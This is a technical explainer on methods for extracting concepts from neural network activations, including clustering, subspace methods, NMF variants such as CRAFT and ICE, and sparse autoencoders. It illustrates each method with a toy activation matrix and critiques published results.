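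ACE can locate concepts in new images. Ghorbani and colleagues segmented 1,000 new images and assigned each segment to the most similar concept. Posada-Moreno and colleagues therefore overstate the difference when they say that earlier methods such as ACE can tell whether a concept is present in a new image but not where. Still, ACE's locations are coarser than theirs and take more work to obtain, and the outlines come from the segmentation algorithm, not from the network.

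ECLAD's finer masks should help most with small structures. It extracted concepts from a DenseNet-121 network trained to grade eye disease in retinal photographs, and the researchers identified these concepts as tiny bulges in blood vessels, fatty deposits and the vessels themselves. A superpixel could easily merge such a bulge with the tissue around it.

ECLAD's main drawback is its memory use. ResNet-18, one of the networks it was tested with, has four main stages with 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels. Taking the output of all four would give 960 numbers per pixel, or about 48 million for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. In *Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0*, Posada-Moreno, Müller and colleagues (2023) process the images in batches because of this memory requirement. They also replace ECLAD's importance score, which needed one evaluation per image for every combination of concept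 and class, with one that needs a single evaluation per image.

If the last layer has a 7 by 7 grid, enlarging it to 224 by 224 produces 50,176 rows from only 49 measured positions, so any finer detail in the masks has to come from earlier layers. When layers are joined, a layer with larger activations or more channels contributes more to the distance and can dominate the clustering unless the analyst rescales the layers first.

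The main objection to clustering also applies to ECLAD. A pixel is less likely than a segment to cover two objects, but it can still have two properties. For example, a pixel in a red letter A is both red and part of an A, but k-means assigns it to only one concept.

### Concepts as subspaces

*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) defines a concept as a subspace, meaning all the activations you can build by adding and subtracting multiples of a few basis vectors. With one basis vector, the subspace is a line through zero, and examples of the concept can differ only in strength. With two, it is a plane, so examples can also differ in kind. For instance, a dog's face might produce different activations from the front and from the side, and both could belong to the same concept.

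Ordinary k-means isn't designed to find such subspaces, because it groups points that are close together. Two points can be far apart and still lie on the same line, as a and b do. MCD therefore uses sparse subspace clustering, which tries to write each row as a combination of a few other rows. In the toy matrix, b is twice a, and d is three times c, so each pair belongs together regardless of strength. Vielhaben and colleagues take the activations at individual grid positions as their rows and proceed in five steps:

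1. Draw a random sample of rows and find a small set of coefficients that rebuilds each row from the others. A row may not use itself.
2. Remove rows that need unusually large coefficients, since these don't fit well into any subspace, and recalculate the coefficients for the rest.
3. Link rows that use each other, with larger coefficients giving stronger links.
4. Apply spectral clustering, which divides this network of links into groups with strong links inside and weak links between them.
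5. Run principal component analysis on each group, and keep enough directions to cover the group's main variation. These directions are the basis of the concept.

Concepts can have different numbers of basis vectors. The analyst can set the number of concepts in advance or have the clustering step determine it from the structure of the links.

MCD also lets a patch have more than one concept. Step 4 still puts each row into a single group, even a row like patch e, which is linked to two groups because rebuilding it takes both a and c. But once the subspaces are known, MCD writes every row as a sum of one part from each subspace, plus a remainder at right angles to all of them, so a mixed patch can have two large parts. The mixed rows may still have distorted the subspaces during clustering.

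This sum is unique only if no subspace overlaps with the span of the others. Vielhaben and colleagues assume only that no two subspaces overlap, which they report always held in their experiments, but this condition is too weak to guarantee uniqueness. For example, the lines through a, c and e meet only at zero, yet e can be written either as one unit along the third line or as a + c, one unit along each of the first two. Such overlaps are unlikely in a layer with 2,048 channels and only a few concepts, but the risk grows as the total number of basis vectors across concepts approaches the number of channels.

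Vielhaben and colleagues compared several ways of finding concepts in the last hidden layer of a ResNet50, using ten ImageNet classes. For each class, they added concepts until the concepts covered half the squared length of the classifier's weight vector for that class.

| Method | Average number of concepts | Average dimensions per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse subspace clustering | 4.8 | 44.2 |
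| K-means, with a subspace fitted to each cluster | 2.7 | 74.7 |
| Principal component analysis | 146.7 | 1 |

The researchers conclude that subspaces give much more concise explanations, since about five of them cover as much as 147 single directions. This is true of the number of concepts, but the five subspaces contain about 212 directions in total, more than the 147 they replace. The comparison also labels principal component analysis as ICE, although ICE gets its non-negative concept vectors from matrix factorization. It therefore doesn't show how many non-negative concepts would cover the same share.

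The shorter description is harder to interpret. An analyst can show people the patches in which a 44-dimensional concept is strongest, but two of those patches may use quite different directions within it. A subspace also contains the opposite of every direction in it. MCD measures a concept's strength by the length of the activation's component in the subspace, so it gives the same strength to a pattern and its exact opposite. Fel, Kowal and Byun's figure of two to four dimensions per concept raises the question of whether a group with 44 dimensions is really one concept, though it doesn't refute MCD's figure because it comes from a different model and method.

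Vielhaben and colleagues recognise that making the subspaces as large as possible wouldn't help, because one subspace that covers everything explains nothing. They found the k-means concepts in their comparison broad and hard to tell apart. When they forced the subspaces to be orthogonal, a golden retriever's head and fur were no longer separate concepts. Related parts of an animal probably have related activations, which orthogonal subspaces can't represent well.

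Vielhaben and colleagues criticise ACE for relying on so many heuristics before and after clustering. Their method, MCD, avoids ACE's segmentation, filling and frequency rules but has some heuristics of its own. They chose the outlier cutoff, the 75th percentile, by experiment, and it would remove a quarter of the sampled rows. They found that the results hardly changed when they varied another setting, which controls how many other rows can be used to rebuild a row.

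### Subspaces found from segments

HU-MCD, Grobrügge and colleagues' successor to MCD, still uses subspaces but finds them from segments instead of grid positions. Each masked segment gives one row, and the method then applies sparse subspace clustering and principal component analysis, as MCD does. MCD's concept maps are blocky, and its concepts for a single class closely resemble each other. Using segments addresses both weaknesses, and people found HU-MCD's concepts easier to recognise and tell apart.

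Grobrügge and colleagues also use the segments to choose K, the number of clusters. They set it to the average number of segments per image, so a class with simple pictures gets fewer concepts than a class with busy ones. This is less arbitrary than using 25 for every class, but the number of segments in an image can differ from the number of concepts in its class. A photograph of a car may contain four wheel segments that belong to one concept, and a class may have twenty recurring parts even though any one photograph shows only six.

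For the class "tailed frog", HU-MCD found human hands as one of the concepts, presumably because people often hold the frogs in the photographs. The analyst can check how much the hands contribute to the class score.

These improvements bring back some of ACE's drawbacks. HU-MCD needs a separate segmentation model and a masked pass through the classifier for every segment, whereas MCD needs one pass per image. To divide an image into concept regions, HU-MCD also assigns each segment to the concept with the largest part. The regions therefore show only one concept per patch, although the sum still includes the smaller parts.

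## Splitting patches into parts by matrix factorization

K-means must put patch e of the toy matrix in one group, although its activations are the sum of those of a and c. Matrix factorization keeps the formula A ≈ ZD but lets a row of Z have several non-zero entries, so a patch can contain one unit of one concept and two of another. Of the two main methods, principal component analysis (PCA) requires the concept vectors to be at right angles to each other, while non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) allows no negative numbers in Z or D.

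### PCA on the toy matrix

PCA finds the direction that accounts for as much of A as possible, then keeps adding the next best direction at right angles to all the earlier ones until it has K. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the average activations first, as is usual. We skip the subtraction here so that the formula A = ZD stays unchanged.

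With K = 2, PCA finds the concept vectors (0.60, 0.40, 0.70) and (−0.73, 0.63, 0.26). NMF finds (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1).

| Patch | Activations | PCA codes | NMF codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 0, 1) | 1.89, −1.20 | 1, 0 |
| b | (4, 0, 2) | 3.78, −2.39 | 2, 0 |
| c | (0, 1, 1) | 1.10, 0.89 | 0, 1 |
| d | (0, 3, 3) | 3.29, 2.68 | 0, 3 |
| e | (2, 1, 2) | 2.98, −0.30 | 1, 1 |
| f | (2, 2, 3) | 4.08, 0.59 | 1, 2 |

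Both solutions reproduce all six patches exactly, apart from rounding, but the NMF codes are much easier to read. They show that b is twice a, that d is three times c, and that e contains one unit of each pattern. In the PCA codes, every patch contains a good deal of the first vector, which blends both patterns, and patches a and b contain a negative amount of the second.

A negative amount of a visual pattern is hard to picture, and negative codes also cause problems when the analyst removes a concept to see what the model does without it. For example, removing the first PCA vector from patch a leaves (0.87, −0.75, −0.32). A layer that ends in a ReLU never outputs negative numbers, so the rest of the classifier would receive an input unlike any it was trained on.

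Fel and colleagues point out in their 2023 comparison of extraction methods that PCA may also overlook a pattern that hardly varies, because it is designed to capture variation. If every photograph of a dog breed shows the head, the head contributes little to the differences between photographs, so PCA may not treat it as important for the class.

PCA has the smallest possible reconstruction error for any given number of concepts. On the last layer of ResNet50, Fel and colleagues measured a relative error of 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. NMF's restriction to non-negative numbers therefore added little error, while k-means' limit of one concept per patch added more. PCA is also faster to compute, so Mikriukov and colleagues use it alongside NMF, whose concepts they consider easier to interpret.

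### Why non-negative numbers give parts

Patch a has a zero in channel 2. If Z and D contain no negative numbers, nothing can cancel a positive contribution, so every concept present in patch a must also have a zero in channel 2. Likewise, every concept present in patch c must have a zero in channel 1.

In all six rows, channel 3 equals channel 2 plus half of channel 1. Two concept vectors that fit the matrix exactly must also obey this rule. That leaves only (2, 0, 1) as the direction for the concept in a and (0, 1, 1) for the concept in c. This argument doesn't apply to PCA, because its first vector can add to channel 2 for patch a and its second vector can subtract the same amount.

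Researchers say that NMF gives a representation by parts because concepts can only add to a patch, so the analyst can describe the patch as a list of what it contains.

But the argument relied on patches that contain one pattern without the other. If the matrix had only rows e and f, the vectors (2, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 3) would fit it as well as (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Similarly, if a headlamp never appears in a photo crop without a bumper, NMF may return "headlamp and bumper" as one concept, and the non-negativity constraint does not prevent this. More generally, NMF often has several solutions, and the starting point can affect which one the analyst gets.

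The codes are also less sparse than the word "parts" suggests. Fel and colleagues report a sparsity of 0.68 for EfficientNetV2, 0.44 for ResNet50 and 0.64 for MobileNetV2. They describe this as the proportion of non-zero codes, but k-means, which has exactly one non-zero code per row, scores 0.95. The measure must therefore be the proportion of zeros, and the k-means score implies 20 concepts. On that reading, an average row from ResNet50 has non-zero codes for about 11 of the 20 concepts, so an analyst who wants a short description of one image has to ignore the small codes.

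### Solving for the two factors

NMF minimizes the same squared error as the other methods, subject to its own condition:

minimize ½‖A − ZD‖² with Z ≥ 0 and D ≥ 0

The double bars stand for the sum of the squared entries once the result is squared, and the ½ only makes the derivatives tidier. Finding the best Z and D together is a hard problem, for which no fast exact method is known. It becomes easy if one of the two factors is fixed, because each half is then a non-negative least squares problem, which has no false minima to get stuck in. The standard approach alternates between the two halves:

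1. Hold D fixed and find the best non-negative codes for each patch.
2. Hold Z fixed and find the best non-negative concept vectors.
3. Repeat until the error hardly falls any more.

Suppose we start on the toy matrix with patches e and c as the concept vectors. Patch a equals e minus c, but the codes can't be negative, so the best approximation of a is two thirds of e. After step 1, the total squared error is 5. Step 2 changes the first concept vector from (2, 1, 2) to about (2.53, 0.46, 1.73) and hardly changes the second, which reduces the error to 2.3. In the next round, the mixed patch e no longer matches a single concept vector, and the algorithm begins to split it, assigning it 0.79 of the first concept and 0.61 of the second.

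Neither step can increase the error. However, CRAFT (Fel et al.) notes that the procedure only guarantees a local minimum, which is a solution that small changes can't improve. A quite different solution may have a smaller error.

Once D is known, step 1 alone is also enough to describe a new patch. For a patch with activations (0, 2, 1), ordinary least squares would give a weight of −1/9 to (2, 0, 1) and 14/9 to (0, 1, 1). Non-negative least squares gives them weights of 0 and 3/2, which rebuilds the patch as (0, 1.5, 1.5). The fit is slightly worse, but neither weight is negative.

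*The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* gives a shortcut for this step, which is to multiply the new activations by the concept vectors. This gives the right codes for PCA, because the vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, but generally not for NMF. With NMF, patch c would get 1 for the first concept and 2 for the second instead of 0 and 1, so a map of the first concept would highlight patch c even though the concept is absent there.

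### ICE factorizes grid positions

ICE, the method of Zhang and colleagues, applies NMF to the activations at single positions of a network's feature map. Its procedure has four stages:

1. Run the images of one class through the network and stack the activations of all positions into A.
2. Factorize A into Z and D with NMF.
3. For each concept, average the codes over the positions of an image, and use the images with the highest averages as examples.
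4. Lay the codes of each example back over the image as a map, rescale them to run from 0 to 1, and highlight the region where they exceed 0.5.

If every image is rescaled separately, stage 4 requires care because the strongest position always gets the value 1, even in an image that contains almost none of the concept. This is harmless in the examples, which have high codes anyway, but it can mislead in an arbitrary new image.

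Zhang and colleagues call their method invertible because multiplying Z by D reconstructs activations that the rest of the classifier can process. ACE can't reconstruct activations because it discards most of its segments. With ICE, the analyst can compare the classifier's predictions on the reconstructed and original activations, and split a class score into one contribution per concept plus whatever the factorization failed to capture.

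Like Vielhaben and colleagues, Fel and colleagues associate ICE with PCA. Their 2023 comparison lists ICE under NMF but also cites the ICE paper as a source for PCA. The confusion probably arises because Zhang and colleagues tested PCA and k-means in the same framework. They found that PCA reproduced the predictions best, but people had the most trouble recognising its concepts, so they recommended NMF.

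ICE also works outside image classification. In *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) applied it to YOLOv5, a network that finds objects and draws boxes around them. They took the boxes around people in street scenes and other photographs and extracted 10 concepts at each of three layers. They looked through all 30 and kept three, which they labelled legs, head and torso. Some of the other 27 were the same body parts found again at another layer.

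### CRAFT factorizes crops

CRAFT applies NMF to crops instead of grid positions. For a class such as "chain saw", the analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Collect images that the model classifies as chain saws and cut crops from them.
2. Resize each crop to the input size, run it through g, and average the activations over the grid. Each crop gives one row of A.
3. Factorize A into codes Z and a dictionary D with NMF.
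4. For each concept, look at the crops with the highest codes and try to name what they share.
5. Estimate each concept's effect on the class score, for which CRAFT uses total Sobol indices.
6. To explain a new image, run it through g, hold D fixed, and solve for its codes by non-negative least squares.

For the "chain saw" class in a version of ResNet50, Fel and colleagues found concepts they interpreted as the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. The last four are parts of the scene, not the tool, like the jerseys ACE found for "basketball".

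Choosing examples by their codes works better than choosing the patches nearest a cluster's centre. In the toy matrix, b has the highest code for one concept and d has the highest for the other, and both patches are pure, meaning they contain only one concept. But a code measures how much of a concept a patch contains, not how pure the patch is. Patch f has two units of the second concept, so it ranks above c, which has one unit and nothing else. To find purer examples, an analyst could divide each code by the patch's total strength.

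Averaging over the grid has a drawback that the CRAFT paper doesn't discuss. Non-negativity relies on zeros to separate patterns, and a channel's average over the 49 positions is zero only if the channel is zero at all of them. Pooled rows therefore have fewer zeros than the single positions that ICE uses, which makes non-negativity less effective at separating patterns. Small crops reduce the problem because they contain fewer patterns.

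### Breaking a concept down at an earlier layer

The top crops for a concept sometimes have no evident theme, possibly because the network has already merged several patterns at the chosen layer. Fel and colleagues' remedy is to apply CRAFT again to that concept, at an earlier layer where the patterns may still be apart:

1. Rank all crops by their code for the unclear concept, and keep the top 10%.
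2. Run these crops through the network again, but only as far as an earlier layer.
3. Factorize the new activations with NMF. The resulting vectors are the sub-concepts.

With 2,000 crops, the second factorization would use 200. In the paper's example, a concept of the class "parachute" splits into three sub-concepts. If one of these is still unclear, the analyst can go back another layer. Fel and colleagues regard the usual extraction as the first step of the same procedure, because the model's output has already grouped the images into a class and extraction at an earlier layer breaks that class into concepts.

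They don't give a rule for when to stop or which earlier layer to use. The analyst keeps splitting concepts that are hard to understand, so the result depends on the analyst's patience and judgment. In their tests, people tended to find that a crop fitted its sub-concept better than the parent concept.

The threshold of 10% is also arbitrary. If only 2% of the crops contain the concept, four fifths of the selected crops don't, and their contents will turn up among the sub-concepts. If 40% contain it, the selection leaves out the weaker three quarters of the examples, and perhaps a whole variant of the concept. Plotting the sorted codes before choosing a threshold would reveal both problems.

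A parent concept and its sub-concepts are linked only by the crops the sub-concepts come from, which are those in which the parent was strong. The parent is not the sum of its sub-concepts, because their vectors belong to different layers with different channels, and no equation turns one into the other.

### Finding a concept in a photograph

In ICE, the codes at the grid positions form a map of where each concept is. CRAFT averages over the grid, so an image has only one code per concept. To locate the concept in the image, Fel and colleagues calculate how much its code would change if each pixel changed slightly.

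Activations are computed from pixels, and codes are computed from activations. Standard software can calculate how the activations change with the pixels. Calculating how the codes change with the activations is harder because no fixed formula gives the codes. A solver finds them iteratively, and backpropagating through every iteration would be slow.

Replacing the solver with the pseudo-inverse, a fixed matrix that gives the ordinary least squares solution, would drop the ban on negative codes. For the toy dictionary, the pseudo-inverse makes the second code respond to small changes in the three channels at rates of −2/9, 5/9 and 4/9. These rates are right for patch e, which contains both concepts, but wrong for the new patch (0, 2, 1), whose first code is zero and stays at zero when its activations change a little. Only the second code can then adjust to fit the patch, so the true rates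 are 0, 1/2 and 1/2.

CRAFT gets the right rates by implicit differentiation. It starts from two facts about any solution of a non-negative least squares problem:

- If a code is positive, changing it slightly in either direction can't reduce the error, so the derivative of the error with respect to that code is zero.
- If a code is zero, only a negative value could reduce the error further.

The new codes must satisfy the same conditions after a small change in the activations, which gives a set of linear equations for how fast each code changes. The calculation needs only the finished factorization, not the steps that led to it. It also needs some auxiliary numbers that scikit-learn's commonly used NMF program doesn't return, so Fel and colleagues wrote their own solver.

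With both links, the analyst can apply any derivative-based heatmap method to a concept's code instead of the class score. Fel and colleagues used Grad-CAM for the chain saw. Methods that don't use derivatives also work. For example, the analyst can cover part of the image, solve for the codes again, and see which codes fall.

ResNet50 classifies a photograph of an astronaut as a shovel. CRAFT produces one heatmap showing where "dirt" appears in the photograph and another showing where "ski pants" appear. The "ski pants" heatmap marks the astronaut's trousers, and Fel and colleagues say the model had probably never seen such trousers during training.

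The label "ski pants" could mean that the model represents the astronaut's space suit as ski pants, or only that the dictionary contains no better match. The dictionary comes from images that the model labels "shovel", and the solver has to describe the astronaut with the concept vectors in that dictionary, so the closest one receives a code even if none fits the suit well. The reconstruction error helps to distinguish the two explanations. If the dictionary rebuilds the astronaut's activations about as well as those of an ordinary shovel photograph, the "ski pants" description is more credible.

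### How many concepts

Cai, Gu and Kenney (2022), in *Rank Selection for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, call the number of concepts the only tuning parameter in NMF. An analyst using CRAFT also has to choose the crop size, and the two choices interact because a smaller crop contains fewer patterns. *Cluster Paths* (2025), which compares CRAFT with another method, varied both settings in a small search and sensibly chose their values using internal diagnostics, without looking at the scores in the final comparison.

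The choice of the number of concepts, K, matters more for NMF than for PCA. *Uncovering Latent Patterns in Program-Associated Library Attendance through Background Adjustment* (2026) explains that PCA keeps its earlier vectors when the analyst asks for one more, whereas NMF may change all of them. For the toy matrix, both methods return (0.60, 0.40, 0.70) with K = 1. With K = 2, PCA keeps this vector and adds another, while NMF replaces it with (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). An analyst who moves from 10 to 15 concepts with NMF therefore can't assume that the names given to the first 10 still apply.

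The single vector for K = 1 also shows the effect of using too few concepts, because it blends both patterns. Its two highest codes belong to f and b, which have little in common apart from being strong. In photographs, the top patches of such a concept would show things that people can name separately, such as wheels in some and windows in others. The top patches can look just as mixed when the layer itself has merged the patterns, so it makes sense to try a larger K, which takes less work, before going to an earlier layer.

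With K = 3, NMF has one more concept vector than it needs to reproduce the toy matrix. It can use the extra vector to store patch e as its own pattern, or split the first pattern between two copies of the same vector, and the error is zero either way. When K is too large, the extra concepts therefore appear as near-duplicates, fixed combinations of other concepts, or concepts that occur in only a few patches.

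*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) describes similar problems in language models. It tried 10 to 50 concepts. The number hardly affected accuracy, but above 20 the concepts became less meaningful and harder to tell apart. Even at 20, the paper could confidently call only a little over half of them meaningful.

Several researchers use the reconstruction error to choose the number of concepts, K. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) uses the smallest K that at least halves the error compared with having no concepts, which gave K = 20 for its model of images and text. This rule can choose too few concepts. For the toy matrix, the squared error is 71 with no concepts, 15.6 with one and 0 with two. One concept removes 78% of the error, so the rule would choose K = 1 even though the matrix contains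 two patterns.

An analyst who plans to use NMF can run PCA first to get a quick lower bound on NMF's error. If the averages are not subtracted from the activations, PCA's error with K directions is never higher than NMF's error with K concepts. For example, if 10 PCA directions leave half of the squared activations unexplained, NMF with 10 concepts will leave at least half unexplained.

A factorization with a small reconstruction error may still explain the predictions poorly, because the small part of the activations it leaves out can contain information the classifier needs. Kůr and colleagues prove that the reconstruction error limits how much the model's outputs can change, but this limit depends on how sensitive the rest of the network is to changes in its input, and it may be too loose to be useful. When Bhusal and colleagues ran a ResNet-34 on activations reconstructed by CRAFT, accuracy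 for the class "Train" was only 40%.

Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the number of concepts by how well the rebuilt activations preserve the model's predictions. They tested 5 to 50 concepts per class, in steps of 5, for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and 200 bird species. Adding concepts always preserved the predictions better, so they found no natural stopping point. With 30 or more concepts, the model was 2 to 5% less accurate on NMF or PCA reconstructions than on the original activations. In their tests with people, they extracted only 10 concepts per class and gave participants the five with the highest weights.

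Their design separates the number of concepts to extract from the number to show, which analysts often treat as the same. *ConSim* (2025), a study of language models, supports this distinction. It tried between 3 and 500 concepts and chose the number by testing, on a small set of examples, how well the explanation helped someone predict the model's output. The best number was often very high, which the paper attributes to showing only the most important concepts. This is consistent with the finding that concepts get worse above 20, because extra concepts can be poor on average and still make the few important ones cleaner by capturing odd patterns that would otherwise mix with them.

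Error on the images used for the extraction almost always falls as K grows, so it is a poor guide to choosing K. Error on images left out of the extraction is a better guide. The study of library attendance used this test on 92 events. It left out one year at a time, factorized the rest, measured the error on the missing year, and checked whether the concept vectors had changed. It tried two to seven patterns and settled on three. The same method works for photographs if all crops from one photograph stay together. Otherwise, crops in the test set overlap with crops in the training set, and the measured error is too low.

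Cai and colleagues offer a formal alternative, a hypothesis test that repeats the factorization on resampled data and allows for the solver's own errors. They did not design the test for image activations. Overlapping crops aren't independent samples, so an analyst would probably have to resample whole photographs here too.

The example in the software package by Fel and colleagues uses 10 concepts and crops of 64 pixels, while the experiments in the CRAFT paper used 25 concepts. So it seems reasonable to try about 10, 20 and 30 concepts, compare the errors on unseen images, and look at the top patches for each setting. If two settings perform similarly, the larger one is safer as long as the analyst shows people only the most important concepts.

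### Where CRAFT falls short

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats the limits that CRAFT's developers acknowledge: some concepts are hard to define or label, and showing people a selection of patches may lead them to see what they expect. Images generated to activate a concept as strongly as possible can help, but only partly. How well people understand the explanations also remains an open question, and the thesis calls for a way to measure this.

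NMF also needs many images of the class. The package's recommended minimum is 500, ten times as many as ACE used. ImageNet has enough, but there may not be 500 photographs of a rare disease or a new product defect, and the concepts may then be poor.

NMF does not allow negative numbers, which limits CRAFT to layers whose activations are zero or positive. Setting negative activations to zero lets NMF run on any layer but discards information. Mikriukov and colleagues did this in their study of manipulated images, where they factorized the change that a manipulation causes in the activations. Most of the resulting concepts pushed the prediction towards the attacker's chosen class, as expected, but one of the three usually strengthened the original class. They suspect that this is partly because the negative values were discarded. The framework for multimodal models instead uses semi-NMF, which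 allows negative numbers in one of the two factors.

NMF can also be too slow when the number of concepts is large. In the *ConSim* experiments, some runs with many concepts didn't finish within the time allowed. Dictionaries of 10 to 30 concepts for a single class don't have this problem, but a dictionary that covers every class of a large dataset needs far more concepts.

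## Sparse autoencoders for large datasets and transformers

NMF needs non-negative activations and a matrix small enough to factorize all at once. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018) could rely on non-negative activations because many convolutional networks used ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Transformer activations include negative values, and a large dataset makes the matrix hard to factorize all at once.

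### Where the negative numbers come from

*Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (2024) says that NMF can't be applied to transformers because they use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that lets some negative values through. GELU is only part of the reason, since it never outputs less than about −0.17. Most of the negative numbers arise because analysts usually record activations after the next linear layer, which can output any number. The model adds that layer's output to the token that entered the block, so tokens would contain negative numbers even if the transformer used ReLU.

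The problem also affects newer convolutional networks. ConvNeXt, introduced in *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), copies the transformer's layout, with a single GELU between two linear layers in each block.

Adding a constant to every channel to make all values non-negative loses less information than setting the negative values to zero, but it removes the zeros that NMF relies on. For example, if every channel is at least 5 after the shift, there are no zeros to force any concept to be absent from a patch.

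### Semi-NMF and convex NMF

Semi-NMF drops half of the condition. The codes Z must still be zero or positive, but the dictionary D may contain any numbers:

minimize ½‖A − ZD‖² with Z ≥ 0

A patch's activation is still a sum of concepts with nonnegative weights, but a concept can now lower some channels while raising others. The solver alternates as in NMF, except that it finds D by ordinary least squares.

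Without the condition on D, the argument that non-negative numbers give parts no longer holds. In the toy matrix, NMF had to use the directions of patches a and c, (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Semi-NMF could equally well return (4, −1, 1) and (−2, 2, 1). Two thirds of the first plus one third of the second gives (2, 0, 1), and the reverse proportions give (0, 1, 1). These directions still fit all six patches perfectly, but every patch now contains both concepts.

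*A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* adds a penalty, the sum of the codes multiplied by a constant, to the error that semi-NMF minimizes. If all concept vectors have length one, the codes of patch a add up to 2.2 with the NMF directions and 3.8 with the alternative pair, so the penalty favours the solution in which a is pure. The penalty also applies when solving for the codes of a new image.

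Convex NMF, the method used in *Understanding Video Transformers*, restricts D in another way. Each concept vector must be a weighted average of rows of A:

D = SA, where S has no negative entries and each of its rows adds up to one

The codes must again be zero or positive. In the toy matrix, no average of patches can equal (4, −1, 1), because no patch has a negative value in channel 2. The only averages that fit all six patches exactly lie in the directions of a and c. But if the matrix contained only the mixed patches e and f, convex NMF would have to return them as its concepts. Convex NMF also needs one weight for every pair of patch and concept, which is computationally demanding when there are many patches. An analyst can reduce the number of weights by averaging cluster centres instead of individual patches.

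### Codes from a small network

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses ImageNet to show how large A can get. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, and DINOv2, with a 14 by 14 grid of patches per image, turns them into more than 250 million rows of 768 numbers. At four bytes per number, A would take about 770 gigabytes. The usual solvers for NMF, PCA and k-means take the whole matrix as input and aren't naturally suited to learning from one batch at a time.

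A sparse autoencoder (SAE) keeps the formula A ≈ ZD but doesn't solve a separate problem for each patch's codes. A small network called the encoder computes them in one pass:

Z = σ(AW + b)

The matrix W has one row per channel and one column per concept, and b adds an offset for each concept. The function σ sets negative values, and often small positive ones, to zero. The decoder, a second linear layer, multiplies the codes by D to rebuild the activations, so its weights are the dictionary.

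For the toy matrix, we can write down an encoder that gives the NMF codes for all six patches. Let the first column of W be (½, 0, 0), the second (0, 1, 0), and b zero. The first code is then half of channel 1, and the second is channel 2. For example, patch f = (2, 2, 3) gets codes 1 and 2.

An SAE's dictionary usually has more concepts than the layer has channels, often several times as many. A patch can then have countless exact descriptions, so SAEs use sparsity to choose among them. The TopK rule enforces sparsity directly by keeping the k largest codes of each patch and setting the rest to zero. With k = 1, patch f would keep only its second code, which is 2, and lose the first pattern. Like k-means, this allows one concept per patch, but the concept can have any strength.

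The older way to get sparse codes is to penalize their sum. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, use this penalty in PatchSAE, an SAE for the tokens of CLIP. The penalty shrinks all codes, including the correct ones. If a concept vector has length one and the penalty constant is 0.5, a code that should be 3 comes out as 2.5. TopK avoids this shrinkage but allows a patch of empty sky as many concepts as a patch of a crowd. The BatchTopK variant fixes only the average number of concepts per patch, so busy patches can have more.

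Training repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of patches and compute their codes with the encoder.
2. Multiply the codes by D to rebuild the activations.
3. Measure the squared error, plus the penalty if there is one.
4. Adjust W, b and D slightly in the direction that reduces the total, then take the next batch.

The analyst never has to hold all of A or Z in memory. With 3,840 concepts and 768 channels, W and D together contain about 5.9 million numbers, regardless of the number of patches.

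### What a single pass costs

The encoder applies the same matrix to every patch, so its codes are often worse than the best ones for a given dictionary. For the new patch (0, 2, 1), non-negative least squares gives 1.5 units of the second concept, while the encoder above gives 2, which doubles the squared error from 0.5 to 1. Fel and colleagues observe that one optimization step in NMF is much like a linear layer followed by a ReLU. On this view, NMF's solver is an encoder with many such layers, while an SAE's encoder has only one.

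In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy is lost by estimating codes with an SAE's encoder. They used synthetic activations, for which they knew the true dictionary and codes. They trained SAEs, froze the dictionaries, and solved for each sample's codes again with an iterative method. For a TopK SAE with about 3,000 concepts, this raised the correlation between estimated and true codes from 0.86 to 0.95. It also raised R², the share of the variance in the activations that the reconstruction captured, from 81% to 92%. With about 12,000 concepts, the SAE had failed to find the true dictionary, and better codes made hardly any difference.

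An analyst who trusts the dictionary and has only a few images to explain can therefore skip the encoder and solve for the codes directly. Choi and colleagues also replace the encoder during training, mainly to make results consistent across runs.

### Reconstruction on DINOv2

Fel and colleagues compared SAEs with the two relaxed forms of NMF on the same 250 million DINOv2 tokens. They rescaled each channel to a common mean and spread, then trained for 50 passes through the data. Each dictionary had 2,000 concepts, and 90% of the codes were zero. One of the SAEs used JumpReLU, which sets a code to zero if it falls below a learned threshold.

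| Method | R² |
|---|---|
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9% |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% |
| SAE with a penalty on the codes | 83.9% |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% |

Semi-NMF thus left about three times as much variance unexplained as the TopK SAE. This gap must come from how the researchers trained semi-NMF, not from its constraints. Semi-NMF requires only that the codes be zero or positive, and an SAE's codes already are, so any solution the SAE finds is also available to semi-NMF. With a perfect solver, semi-NMF would do at least as well at the same sparsity.

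Both forms of NMF were trained by gradient descent with a sparsity penalty on the codes, whereas semi-NMF is usually fitted by alternating between exact solutions. The penalty probably explains part of the gap, since the SAE that used one also scored lower than the TopK SAE. The comparison is good evidence that SAEs are easier to train well on hundreds of millions of patches, but it doesn't show much about how well semi-NMF works on a few thousand.

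Convex NMF is more constrained than an SAE, but this may not explain much of its low score either, because an archetypal SAE reached 89.3% even though its concept vectors had to stay close to weighted averages of the data.

The same paper includes a test in which semi-NMF did slightly better. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, such as gems, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and extracted as many concepts as there were objects in the set. For each object, they then found the concept that best indicated whether the object was in the picture. On DINOv2, accuracy was 83% for semi-NMF and 81% for the TopK SAE, and semi-NMF was also slightly ahead on the three other models. Neither figure is impressive, because with 20 objects and four per picture, always answering "absent" would be right 80% of the time, though it would do much worse for the smaller sets.

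A sparsity of 90% still leaves about 200 of the 2,000 concepts active in a patch. *Into the Rabbit Hull*, a larger study of DINOv2, used 32,000 concepts with an average of only eight active per token, and still reports an R² above 88%.

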